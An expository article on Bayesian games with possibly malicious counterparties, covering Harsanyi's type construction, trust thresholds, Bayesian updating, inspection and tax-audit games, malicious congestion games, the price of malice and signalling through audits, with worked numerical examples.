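# Bayesian games with a counterparty who may be benign or malicious: equilibria, beliefs and the role of priors

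## Modelling a counterparty whose intentions are unknown

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several parties make decisions that affect one another and at least one of them lacks information that another has, usually about what the other party wants or can do. John Harsanyi introduced the model in three papers in 1967 and 1968, and he shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten. Economists and political scientists use Bayesian games to study auctions, elections, wars and regulation. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* gives the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm without knowing the firm's costs, which the managers know.

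In one group of Bayesian games, a user must decide whether to trust a counterparty who is either benign or malicious, knowing only the probability of each. A buyer deciding whether to pay a stranger in advance faces this choice, as does a government deciding whether to sign an arms treaty with a rival who may cheat. The user has to consider more than the odds, because the counterparty knows its own type, can guess how suspicious the user is, and may adjust its behaviour accordingly.

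### Beliefs about beliefs

Before 1967, game theory almost always assumed complete information, which means that every player knows the rules of the game, including what every other player stands to gain or lose. It therefore had little to offer someone unsure of a counterparty's intentions. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, called this limitation "a major analytical deficiency" and traced it to an infinite regress in what players expect of one another.

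In the trust problem, the user's decision depends on how likely the user thinks it is that the counterparty is malicious. A malicious counterparty's conduct depends on what it thinks the user believes, since a trusting user is an easier target than a wary one. So the user also needs an opinion about what the counterparty thinks the user believes, the counterparty needs an opinion about that opinion, and the regress never ends. Harsanyi called these first-order expectations, second-order expectations and so on. Each expectation above the first order is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down. In a game of n players, each player must form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. Robert Aumann had shown how to define such objects rigorously, but Harsanyi thought that any model built from them would remain "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

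According to Faruk Gul's *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (1997), economists had to work either with models that had no uncertainty or with models in which everyone shared the same view of the uncertainty. They could easily imagine a seller who knows more than a buyer, but they had no coherent way to model the situation, because saying that one player knows a fact and the other does not leaves open what either of them will do.

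### Types and a first move by Nature

Harsanyi replaced the intractable game with an equivalent one that existing methods could handle. He first combined everything a player privately knows into a single object, the player's type, which covers the player's preferences, resources and beliefs about everyone else. He showed that the user's ignorance of what the counterparty wants, what it can do, or what consequences its actions would have reduces to ignorance about payoffs. In the trust problem, the counterparty has two possible types, benign and malicious, and the user has one. A user who might or might not have inside information about the counterparty would also have two types.

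He then added a move at the start of the game. Chance, which game theorists treat as a fictitious player called Nature, draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only their own type. In the trust problem, the counterparty is malicious with probability p, called the prior, and benign with probability 1 − p, and only the counterparty learns which.

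After this change, the user knows all the rules, including the odds of the lottery, but has not seen one earlier move. Harsanyi called this complete but imperfect information. Poker players are in the same position, since they know which cards are in the deck but not which ones the other player holds. Game theorists could already solve games of that kind, so Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, tells his students that they already know how to solve these games too.

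The regress disappears because of an assumption about the lottery. Under the common prior, all players start from the same probabilities over types, and they know that they do. Each player's belief about the others is then a conditional probability that anyone can calculate. In the notation of Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, player i's belief about the types of all the others, t₋ᵢ, given player i's own type tᵢ, is

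P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = P(t₋ᵢ, tᵢ) / P(tᵢ)

where P is the common prior.

An example from Gul shows how much players can work out about each other's beliefs when they know the prior and what kind of information each will receive. Someone rolls a die in another room, and two gamblers can each bet on High (4, 5 or 6) or Low (1, 2 or 3). The first will be told whether the number is even and the second whether it is prime, and both know this. Suppose the number is 2. The first gambler hears "even", which leaves 2, 4 and 6, so she gives High a probability of 2/3. She also gives probability 1/3 to the number being 2, in which case the second gambler has heard "prime" and gives High a probability of 1/3. With probability 2/3 he has heard "not prime" and gives High a probability of 2/3. She can work out his beliefs about her beliefs in the same way, and so on to any depth, using only the die and the two rules.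 If she sees him bet Low, she can infer that he heard "prime", conclude that the number is 2, and switch her own bet to Low.

In the trust problem, the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, all depend on p, the probability the user assigns to the counterparty being malicious. The counterparty, even if malicious, knows p and therefore knows exactly how suspicious the user is, and the user knows that it knows. Slantchev stresses this feature because the informed player considers the other player's beliefs when choosing.

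The draw by Nature need not describe a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor that implicitly represents beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi offered a more concrete reading, in which chance picks the players from populations that contain a mixture of types. This is nearly literal for a buyer on a large marketplace, where p is the share of sellers who are malicious. For a government facing one particular rival, there is no such population, and p can only be a degree of belief. Harsanyi postulated that a player who reasons by Bayesian methods will use a subjective probability exactly as they would use a known frequency of the same size, so the two games call for the same decisions. Selten suggested another version, in which each type is a separate player and a lottery decides which of them takes part. The trust problem then has three players: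 the user, a benign counterparty and a malicious one.

Harsanyi acknowledged a drawback of the construction. Nature's draw seems to imply that a player exists for a moment without knowing their own type, but real people know whether they intend to cheat. The construction also works only if a single distribution could have produced all the players' beliefs. In the last of the three papers, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi showed that where such a distribution exists it is essentially unique, and he separated these consistent games from inconsistent ones, which have none. Theorists still dispute whether real parties can be expected to share a prior.

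Gul points out that before Harsanyi, statisticians knew the story of the differently informed gamblers and the economist William Vickrey had used a model of that sort to study auctions. In Gul's account, Harsanyi's contribution was to argue that every situation of unequal information can take this form, and to join it to game theory. Gul describes well-known economists still struggling in the mid-1970s with what the probabilities in their own models meant, a question Harsanyi had answered years before.

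### Equilibrium when types are private

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the second paper, Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the converted game gives a corresponding equilibrium of the original one. The result is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium: a strategy for every type of every player, each a best reply to the others' strategies given the prior. Formally, for each player i and each type tᵢ that player i might have, the action that the strategy prescribes must maximise

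Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

over all available actions a. The sum runs over every combination of types the other players might have, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) is what those types would do, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. In words, the player works out how each action would fare against each kind of opponent, weights the results by how likely that kind of opponent is, and picks the best.

A strategy must specify what a player would do as each possible type, so a malicious counterparty's strategy includes what it would do if it were benign, even though it knows it is not. Slantchev explains that this is because the user does not know the counterparty's type and decides whether to trust it based on what both types would do. The malicious counterparty has to predict that decision, so it must also consider what a benign counterparty would do.

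Slantchev gives an example in which the possible equilibria depend on the prior. An incumbent firm decides whether to build a plant while a rival simultaneously decides whether to enter the market. The rival gains 1 by entering if the incumbent does not build and loses 1 if it does. Only the incumbent knows whether its building costs are high or low. A high-cost incumbent never builds, while a low-cost one prefers to build if it expects entry with probability below 1/2. For every prior, there is an equilibrium in which neither type builds and the rival enters. If the probability q of high costs is 1/2 or less, there are two more. In one, the low-cost incumbent builds and the rival stays out. In the other, the low-cost incumbent builds with probability 1/(2(1 − q)) and the rival enters with probability 1/2. The prior can therefore determine which equilibria are possible, but a rival who believes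 low costs are likely may still enter or stay out, depending on what each side expects of the other.

In some games the prior makes no difference to the equilibrium. Vonk and colleagues describe a state that tries to deter an adversary by threatening to retaliate. The adversary is protected against retaliation with probability 3/4 and exposed with probability 1/4. With the payoffs they chose, each type does better by not attacking, whatever the deterring state does, so in equilibrium neither attacks and the state's threat is a bluff. Any other pair of probabilities would give the same result, because both types act the same way toward the deterring state.

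These games have a single round of simultaneous choices. For games with several moves, theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Every move must be optimal given the beliefs of the player who makes it, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after a move that never happens in equilibrium, so a player's beliefs at that point need separate treatment.

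### The trust threshold

Numbers make the user's problem concrete. Suppose that trust earns the user 1 if the counterparty is benign and loses 9 if it is malicious, and that declining brings 0. The expected payoff from trust is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

which is positive when p is below 0.1. This is the trust threshold, p*. In general it equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 1/(1 + 9). With a prior of 5% trust is worth 0.5 on average, and with a prior of 20% it costs 1 on average. If the possible loss were 99 instead of 9, the user should decline at any prior above 1%.

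In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the benign type honours the user's trust, the malicious type betrays it, and the user trusts if p is below 0.1 and declines if p is above it. When the user declines, no betrayal occurs, but the malicious type's plan to betray is still part of the equilibrium because it is the reason the user declines. A benign counterparty then loses a deal that both sides would have liked, because the user thinks it is too likely to be malicious.

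The threshold applies to the probability of betrayal, which equals the probability of malice only if malicious parties always betray and benign ones never do. If a malicious party betrayed only half the time and behaved well otherwise, the user's expected payoff from trusting would be 1 − 5p, and trusting would be the better choice at any prior below 0.2. What a malicious party does when trusted depends on the kind of malice it has.

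### Three models of malice

"Malicious" can mean that the counterparty wants the user to lose, that it profits from betrayal and does not care about the user, or that it follows a harmful rule regardless of consequences. The payoffs below are one way to represent these types in the running example. The figures for the self-interested type are illustrative.

| Malicious type | Honours the user's trust | Betrays it | User declines |
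|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed preferences | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-interest | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed rule: always betray | extremely low | anything higher | 0 |

A party whose preferences are opposed to the user's gets the user's payoff with the sign reversed. This is the zero-sum game that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed in their 1944 book. At a seminar during the Nobel week, published in edited form as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi remarked that it had "very few real-life applications outside of the military field". No bargain with such a party can benefit both sides, because any arrangement it prefers to no dealings leaves the user worse off. It would rather the user declined to deal with it than behave well itself, so if it does behave well, it must be preparing a larger betrayal.

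Self-interest is the model for an ordinary swindler, who wants the money and has no feelings about the victim. In the table, this type gains 2 by betraying instead of honouring, so a deposit of more than 2, forfeited if it betrays, is enough to keep it honest, whoever receives the deposit. A type with opposed preferences cares only about the user's loss, so a deposit forfeited to a third party has no effect on it. A deposit forfeited to the user has to exceed 10 to deter it, and at that size betrayal leaves the user better off than honest dealing would.

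A commitment type is a party that follows a fixed rule whatever the consequences, such as a fanatic or a machine with a harmful instruction. Harsanyi's framework, which assumes that players maximise their payoffs, can still represent such a party. Harsanyi observed that a strategy a player cannot use is equivalent, in the theory, to one with a payoff so low that the player never chooses it. A party that always betrays is therefore one whose payoff from honouring trust is extremely low. No deposit of ordinary size will change its conduct, but it also does not scheme or care what the user believes.

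In a single encounter without prior observation, all of these types betray a user who trusts them, and the threshold is 0.1 for each. They behave differently once the user can offer incentives or observe the counterparty before deciding. A game can include several of these malicious types, each with its own prior probability.

### Updating on behaviour

Suppose the user does get to watch. Bayes' rule gives the probability of malice after the user has seen some behaviour, the posterior. The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

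posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the counterparty is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a malicious party would show the observed behaviour divided by the probability that a benign one would.

With a prior of 1% (odds of 1 to 99), a sign that is 20 times as likely from a malicious party as from a benign one gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. The counterparty is still probably benign, but 17% is above the 10% threshold, so a user who would have trusted before now declines. At this prior, a sign changes the decision if it is more than 11 times as likely from a malicious party, because the threshold in odds is 1 to 9. Weaker signs can together have the same effect. Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16 if they are independent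 given the type, which raises the posterior to about 14%.

The prior affects the posterior more than many people expect. Magazinnik, in *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, gives the example of an alarm at a nuclear plant. Something is wrong with the reactor on one day in a hundred. The alarm sounds on 99% of those days and on 1% of the others. Over 10,000 days there are 99 true alarms and 99 false ones, so when the alarm sounds, the probability of real trouble is only one half. In odds form, prior odds of 1 to 99 times a likelihood ratio of 99 give posterior odds of 1 to 1.

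In her other example, a political incumbent is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Good incumbents produce low inflation with probability 2/3, and bad ones with probability 1/5. After low inflation, the probability that the incumbent is bad falls from 25% to 1/11, about 9%. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor, but a faulty reactor has no stake in whether the alarm sounds. A bad incumbent who wants another term, and who knows that voters take low inflation as a sign of quality, has a reason to produce it more often than one time in five. If bad incumbents produced it two times in three, as good ones do, voters would learn nothing from low inflation and the probability would stay at 25%.

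The user's sign is open to the same manipulation. Suppose benign parties show it 1% of the time and malicious ones would show it 20% of the time if they didn't try to hide it, which gives the ratio of 20. A malicious party that knows the user's prior and threshold can calculate that the user will keep trusting, whether or not the sign appears, as long as malicious parties show it less than 11% of the time. At 1%, the sign carries no information. How much malicious parties hide the sign depends on what they lose by hiding it and on how the user reacts to it, while the user's best reaction depends on how much they hide it. The equilibrium therefore determines the likelihood ratio along with the strategies. The user can treat the ratio of 20 as constant only against a type that follows a fixed rule.

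## One-shot games: how the share of malicious types sets the equilibrium

A user who doubts a counterparty can often go ahead and check what it does, instead of either trusting it or declining. Checking takes money or effort, so it is worthwhile only when an attack is likely enough, and attacking is worthwhile only when a check is unlikely enough. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do, in a game small enough to solve by hand. The share of malicious parties matters a great deal up to a threshold and hardly at all beyond it.

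### The checking game

Suppose that a benign counterparty never attacks, and that a malicious one either attacks or lies low. The user decides whether to check without seeing the counterparty's type or action. Checking lowers the user's payoff by 5 and always stops an attack in time, while an unchecked attack lowers it by 100. The malicious type is self-interested. It gains G from an unchecked attack, loses F if the user catches it, and gets 0 from lying low.

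Let a be the probability that a malicious party attacks. Attacks then occur in a share p × a of encounters. A user who doesn't check loses 100 × p × a on average, and a user who checks loses 5, so checking is better when attacks occur in more than 5% of encounters.

The attacker makes a similar calculation. If the user checks with probability c, an attack yields (1 − c) × G − c × F on average, which is positive when c is below G/(G + F). With G = 50 and F = 150, the attacker gains on average by attacking if the user checks less than a quarter of the time.

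When p, the share of malicious parties, is below 0.05, attacks come in fewer than 5% of encounters even if every malicious party attacks. The user therefore never checks, so every malicious party attacks.

When the share of malicious types is above 0.05, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness. If the user never checked, every malicious party would attack, the attack rate would exceed 5%, and the user would do better to check. If the user always checked, malicious parties would not attack, and the user would lose 5 each time without preventing anything. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, which is called playing a mixed strategy.

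A player is willing to randomise only when both options are equally good. The user is indifferent when p × a = 0.05, so malicious parties must attack with probability 0.05/p. The attacker is indifferent when the user checks with probability G/(G + F). With G = 50 and F = 150, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Prior p | Malicious party attacks | Attacks among all encounters | User checks | User's average cost |
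|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 5 |

The attack rate stays at 5% because the user's payoffs determine it. The user is indifferent between checking and not checking when the attack rate is 5/100, whatever the share of malicious parties. If the rate were higher, the user would always check, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. If it were lower, the user would never check, and every malicious party would attack. So when more parties are malicious, each of them attacks less often.

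In a large market, an attack probability of 25% can mean that a quarter of the malicious parties attack on a given day, without any of them choosing at random. If the overall attack rate rose from 5% to 8%, more users would check, and some attackers would give up. The definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that these adjustments settle at 5%, though, and they could overshoot in both directions.

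Malicious parties do best when they are rare. Below the threshold, each one earns the full G. Above it, each earns nothing on average, because the user checks just often enough to cancel the gain. The attack rate also stays the same as the malicious share rises above the threshold, which makes the prior hard to estimate. An outsider who sees attacks in 5% of encounters and user checks in 25% of encounters cannot tell from those figures whether 10% or 90% of counterparties are malicious.

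The 5% figure assumes that malicious parties respond to the risk of a check. If they all followed a fixed rule to attack regardless of that risk, the attack rate would equal p, and above 5% the user would check every time. The user's average cost would still be 5, all of it from checks. In a mixed population, if fixed-rule attackers make up less than 5%, the calculating ones attack just often enough to raise the total attack rate to 5%. With 3% fixed-rule attackers and 20% calculating ones, for example, the calculating ones attack one time in ten. With 6% fixed-rule attackers, the user always checks and the calculating ones don't attack.

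### Penalties, audits and commitment

In the checking game, a harsher penalty does not reduce attacks. If the penalty F rises from 150 to 450, the attack rate stays at 5% and the user checks 10% of the time instead of 25%. Attacks that get past the user rise from 3.75% of encounters to 4.5%. The user's savings from checking less exactly offset the losses from the extra successful attacks. Spengler traces this finding to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who contrasted it with the economist Gary Becker's proposal to deter crime with high penalties and little detection effort. Becker's reasoning works if the chance of detection is fixed, but Tsebelis let the inspector respond to the offenders.

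The finding depends on who receives the penalty F, and in the checking game the user gains nothing from it. If the user also collected a reward of 100 for each attacker caught, checking would break even at an attack rate of 5/200, or 2.5%, and attacks would settle at that rate.

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a tax authority that keeps the fines it imposes and faces two kinds of taxpayer. Habitual compliers report their income truthfully whatever the incentives, and strategic taxpayers cheat when it pays. Income is either high or low, and a strategic taxpayer with a high income may report a low one. The authority sees only the reports and decides which of the low ones to audit, at a cost per audit.

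The equilibrium has the same two regions. If strategic taxpayers are few enough, the authority audits nobody and all of them cheat. Otherwise the probability that a strategic taxpayer cheats falls in inverse proportion to their share, and the proportion of all taxpayers who cheat is

(1 − q) × k / (t + F − k)

where q is the proportion with high incomes, k the cost of an audit, t the extra tax due on a high income and F the fine. The share of strategic taxpayers does not appear. Suppose that half of all taxpayers have high incomes, the extra tax and the fine are 1,000 each, and an audit costs 200. Then 5.6% of taxpayers cheat, provided that more than about 11% are strategic. Doubling the fine brings the figure down to 3.6%, because audits become profitable at a lower rate of cheating.

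Roscoe Egger, the Commissioner of Internal Revenue at the time, believed that the proportion of habitual compliers was falling, perhaps rapidly. In the model of Graetz and colleagues, this decline raises evasion only while the share of strategic taxpayers is below the threshold. Above it, taxpayers who become strategic cheat sometimes, and those who were already strategic cheat less often.

That reassurance depends on a simplifying assumption by Graetz and colleagues that the authority can audit as many people as it likes. The checking game makes the same assumption about the user. If the user could check at most 10% of encounters when deterrence requires 25%, every malicious party would attack at any prior, and the attack rate would rise one for one with p. The flat part of the table therefore applies only to a user who can check often enough to deter attacks.

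A user who could make a binding promise to check slightly more than 25% of encounters would do better than in any row of the table where the prior is above the threshold. Attacking would then lose money on average, so no malicious party would attack, and the user would pay about 1.25 per encounter instead of 5. The promise is worth making at any prior above 1.25%, including priors so low that a user without it would never check.

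The promise is hard to keep. Once nobody attacks, each check wastes 5, so the user is tempted to stop, and a malicious party that expects this will attack. For this reason, Graetz and colleagues rejected models in which the tax authority announces an audit policy. They argued that the authority would want to depart from the policy after the returns come in, and that taxpayers who foresee this would ignore such "empty threats". A user can make the promise credible by giving up the decision, for example by signing a contract with an outside inspector who checks a random quarter of all deals. Theorists of inspection games call the advantage of such a commitment inspector leadership.

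### Checks that miss attacks and raise false alarms

In a wireless ad hoc network, devices pass on one another's traffic without a central station, and any neighbour might be an attacker. Each device can run an intrusion detection system, but the system is fallible and uses energy. In *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*, Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006) modelled this problem as a Bayesian game between pairs of nodes, where one node defends itself against another that may be malicious. They studied both a static game and a dynamic one, in which the defender keeps updating its belief about the other node.

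A static game of this kind needs only a few quantities. Put a single value w on what is at stake, so that a successful attack brings the attacker w and costs the defender w, and detection reverses the two amounts. Attacking costs the attacker cₐ and monitoring costs the defender cₘ. The monitor detects an attack with probability α. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm with probability β, and each false alarm costs the defender w. A regular node never attacks. The average payoffs are then:

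| Other node | Defender monitors | Defender does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacker: (1 − 2α)w − cₐ; defender: (2α − 1)w − cₘ | Attacker: w − cₐ; defender: −w |
| Does not attack | Other node: 0; defender: −βw − cₘ | Other node: 0; defender: 0 |

Compared with doing nothing, monitoring improves the defender's average result by 2αw when there is an attack and worsens it by βw when there is none, and it costs cₘ either way. The attack rate at which these effects balance is

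(βw + cₘ) / ((2α + β)w)

The equilibrium also changes from pure to mixed at this prior. Below it, malicious nodes always attack and the defender never monitors. Above it, malicious nodes attack with a probability equal to the threshold divided by p, and the defender monitors with probability (w − cₐ)/(2αw). If w is 100, the attack cost cₐ is 10 and the detection rate α is 90%, the defender monitors half the time.

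False alarms help the attackers. With a monitoring cost of 5, the threshold is 2.8% without false alarms, 5.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 7.9% at a rate of 10%. Alarms set off by regular nodes reduce the defender's payoff from monitoring, so monitoring becomes worthwhile only at a higher level of attacks, and malicious nodes attack up to that level. The frequency of monitoring does not change, because it depends on the attacker's payoffs, which false alarms do not affect.

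Monitoring also fails to deter attacks if the detection rate is too low. In this example, if the monitor detects fewer than 45% of attacks, attacking is profitable even against a defender who always monitors. Malicious nodes then attack at every prior, so the attack rate equals the share of malicious nodes, as it does when the audit budget is small. The defender always monitors above the threshold, and the equilibrium is pure both above and below it.

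### Many players who may each be malicious

In the games so far, one side knows that it is harmless, but in a large system every participant may doubt every other. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) studies this case in congestion games, where players share resources, such as roads or network links, that slow down as more players use them. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that without malicious players, every congestion game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so each driver can settle on a route and have no reason to change.

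In Gairing's version, each player is selfish with probability 1 − p and malicious with probability p. A selfish player minimises their own expected delay, while a malicious player tries to maximise the average delay of the selfish players. The model has no checks or penalties to restrain malicious players.

The simplest example has two drivers, Ann and Bob, and two identical roads on which the delay equals the number of cars. If both drivers are selfish, they take different roads and each has a delay of 1. Now suppose each is malicious with probability p, and that a selfish Ann takes the north road and a selfish Bob the south. A malicious Bob will then take the north road to get in Ann's way, and a malicious Ann will take the south road. On the north road, a selfish Ann meets Bob only if he is malicious, so her expected delay is 1 + p. If she switches to the south road, she meets him only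 if he is selfish, so her expected delay is 1 + (1 − p).

Staying is better for Ann as long as p is at most 1/2. Above that, she is safer on the road that a selfish Bob would use, but once she moves there a malicious Bob will follow her and she will want to move back, so no pair of fixed plans is stable. A mixed equilibrium still exists, since John Nash proved every finite game has one. In this equilibrium, each driver picks a road at random and a selfish driver's expected delay is 1.5.

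Gairing proved a general version of this for symmetric games, in which every player chooses one resource from the same set of identical resources and has the same probability p of being malicious. A pure equilibrium exists if and only if p is at most 1/2 and either there are exactly two resources or the number of resources divides the number of players. His proof also gives a quick way to construct an equilibrium when one exists.

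Whether a pure equilibrium exists can depend more on the number of resources than on the prior. Suppose there are four drivers and three identical roads. If all the drivers are selfish, two share one road, the others have a road each, and nobody gains by moving. But if each driver has even a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, the malicious types of the two drivers with roads to themselves will choose the shared road, where they can delay the most people. The two drivers who share that road then do better to leave it, so there is no pure equilibrium.

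When the resources differ and players have different options, no simple test of this kind is available. Gairing showed that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every case. The result holds when all players have the same probability of being malicious, for any probability between 0 and 1, and also when only one player might be malicious. It holds even if each player has at most four options and at most three players can use any one resource.

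His proof translates logical formulas into games. One player can be malicious and chases a second player around three resources, as in the example with the roads. The second player can escape only to a fourth resource, and stays there only if no other player uses it. The remaining players represent the variables and clauses of a formula, and they leave the fourth resource alone only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the game has a pure equilibrium is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

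In a pure equilibrium, selfish players can use the same route every day even though malicious players know which one it is. Where only mixed equilibria exist, selfish players have to keep their routes unpredictable, because a predictable route would leave them worse off. In a large irregular network, it may be infeasible to compute whether a pure equilibrium exists.

### The price of malice

Selfish players may do poorly even without malicious ones, so the damage that malicious players do has to be measured against that baseline. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) proposed such a measure in *When Selfish Meets Evil*. Computer scientists already used the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium among selfish players divided by the lowest total cost that full cooperation could achieve. Moscibroda and colleagues calculated the same ratio with some malicious players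 present, counting only the selfish players' costs. They divided it by the price of anarchy and called the result the price of malice. A value of 3 means that malicious players triple the selfish players' worst-case cost.

In a game about computer viruses, the computers form a grid, and each owner either installs protection at a cost of 1 or goes without and risks a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. Owners without protection tolerate clusters of up to n/L unprotected computers, where n is the number of computers in the network, because at that size the expected loss equals the cost of protection. Malicious owners falsely claim to have installed protection.

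If the selfish owners don't suspect this, a few liars do a lot of damage. Suppose 10,000 computers form a grid with 100 columns, and the loss from infection is 100. In one equilibrium, the owners in every other column protect themselves. This leaves separate clusters of 100 computers, and the total cost is 10,000. Now suppose there is one liar in each of ten neighbouring protected columns. The liars join eleven clusters into one, which is eleven times as likely to contain the virus's starting point and exposes eleven times as many computers when it does. By Moscibroda and colleagues' formula, the total cost rises to about 21,000, although only 0.1% of the owners are malicious. The damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars until they have joined all the clusters.

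Owners behave differently when they know how many liars there are but not where they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assumed that such owners prepare for the worst possible arrangement, which makes them more willing to buy protection. Selfish owners buy too little protection without this threat, so the threat can bring the group closer to what cooperation would achieve. They called this the Fear Factor and proved that the improvement can never exceed a factor of about 27 in this game, but the proof doesn't show how close any network comes to that limit. The result also depends on the owners being extremely cautious, because they plan for the worst case without assigning it a probability.

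Gairing used almost the same measure in his congestion games, where players do assign probabilities and minimise expected delay. For resources whose delay rises in a straight line with the number of users, the price of anarchy is 5/2. When every player has the same probability p of being malicious, the worst-case ratio depends on the expected number of malicious players, Δ = p × n. Gairing proved that it is at most

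Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ)) / 2

and that some games come as close as one likes to Δ + 2. With one malicious player expected, the worst case is therefore between 3 and 4 times the cost of full cooperation, and with ten it is between 12 and about 15 times. He conjectured that the true figure exceeds Δ by no more than a constant.

In the congestion games, the harm keeps growing as the prior rises because the selfish players cannot make malice unprofitable. In the checking game, by contrast, a rise in the prior from 10% to 50% leaves the user no worse off. The upper bound on harm in the congestion games depends on the expected number of malicious players, not their share, so it is the same for 10% of 100 players as for 1% of 1,000. A low prior therefore does not guarantee little harm in a large system where each malicious player can reach everyone. In the games that Gairing used to establish the figure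 of Δ + 2, a malicious player can occupy every resource at once.

Malicious types can also reduce delays, and in Gairing's example they do so even though the other players are not unusually cautious. Three players each choose between a short route over two links and a long route over three, and the delay on each link equals the number of players on it. If all take the short route, each has a total delay of 2. If all take the long route, their paths overlap and each has a delay of 5. A player who switched alone to the short route would also have a delay of 5, so everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium, even though all three would have less delay if they all took the short route.

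If each player has a small probability p of being malicious and clogging all six links, every link becomes a little slower on average. This slows a three-link route more than a two-link route, which breaks the tie. A selfish player now strictly prefers the short route whatever the other selfish players do, and the only equilibrium has an expected delay of 2 + 4p. At a prior of 1%, the expected delay is 2.04, compared with 5 in the worst equilibrium without malice.

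Gairing showed that the worst-case cost can fall by a factor arbitrarily close to 5/2, but never by more. The gain comes entirely from removing the bad equilibrium. For players who were already taking the short routes, malicious types raise the delay from 2 to 2 + 4p.

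## Signals: when good behaviour is evidence of good intentions

In the checking game, the user gives up some payoff to learn what the counterparty is doing. A benign counterparty that would otherwise lose the deal may also want to show the user that it means no harm. It could announce this, but a malicious party can make the same announcement. Sobel (2007) makes the general argument in *Signaling Games* that if every type wants the same response and messages don't directly affect payoffs, all types will choose whichever message gets the best response, so in equilibrium the user responds to every message in the same way.

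Good behaviour gives the user better evidence of good intentions than words do only if a malicious party is less willing than a benign one to behave that way. Sobel traces the study of such behaviour in economics to Michael Spence, who modelled workers acquiring education to show employers their ability. In Spence's model, employers can infer ability from education because studying is easier for able workers. This is a signalling game, in which an informed player acts and an uninformed player sees the act, updates a belief and responds.

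### An audit as a signal

In the running example, the user trusts only when the probability of malice is below 0.1. Suppose the counterparty can take an independent audit before the user decides. The auditor never catches anyone, so the user learns only whether the counterparty took the audit. Taking it lowers a benign party's payoff by 2 and a malicious party's by more, because the malicious party has to hide things from the auditor. The user's trust is worth V = 10 to either type.

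Suppose first that the audit costs a malicious party 12. Being trusted is worth only 10, so malicious parties skip the audit even if passing it would guarantee trust. Benign parties take it, the user trusts them, and each ends up with 8. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and so reveal themselves. It exists at any prior, because even if 99% of counterparties are malicious, one that has taken the audit is certainly benign.

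Now suppose the audit costs a malicious party only 6. If the user trusted everyone who took it, malicious parties would take it too and gain 4 each. The user would then learn nothing from the audit, so the posterior would equal the prior. When p is below 0.1, the user is willing to trust on the prior alone, so this is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that both types act alike. Benign parties still pay 2 for the audit because the user would take a missing audit as a sign of malice. At these priors there is also a pooling equilibrium without audits, in which the user trusts everyone. The user does equally well in both, and the counterparties do better without audits.

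When p is above 0.1 and the audit costs a malicious party 6, neither pattern can last. If all malicious parties took the audit, the user would decline everyone and nobody would pay for it. If none did, the user would trust everyone who took it, and malicious parties would start taking it. The solution is a semi-separating equilibrium, in which benign parties always take the audit and malicious ones take it with some probability m. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after an audit is

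p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

The user is willing to trust some audited parties and decline others only if this posterior is exactly 0.1, which requires

m = (1 − p) / 9p

At p = 0.2, a malicious party takes the audit with probability 0.44. Of 100 counterparties, 80 are benign and take the audit, and about 9 of the 20 malicious ones do too, so one audited party in ten is malicious. Malicious parties will randomise only if the audit breaks even for them, so the user must trust an audited party with probability equal to the malicious party's audit cost divided by V, which is 6/10.

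| Prior p | Malicious parties that take the audit | Posterior after an audit | User trusts an audited party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (pooling, with audits) | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 11% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 10% | 60% |

The same audit is stronger evidence of good intentions when malicious parties are more common, because each of them is less likely to take it. A benign party is 2.25 times as likely as a malicious one to take the audit when 20% of parties are malicious, and 81 times as likely when 90% are. In both cases, seeing the audit raises the user's belief that the party is benign just to the 90% threshold.

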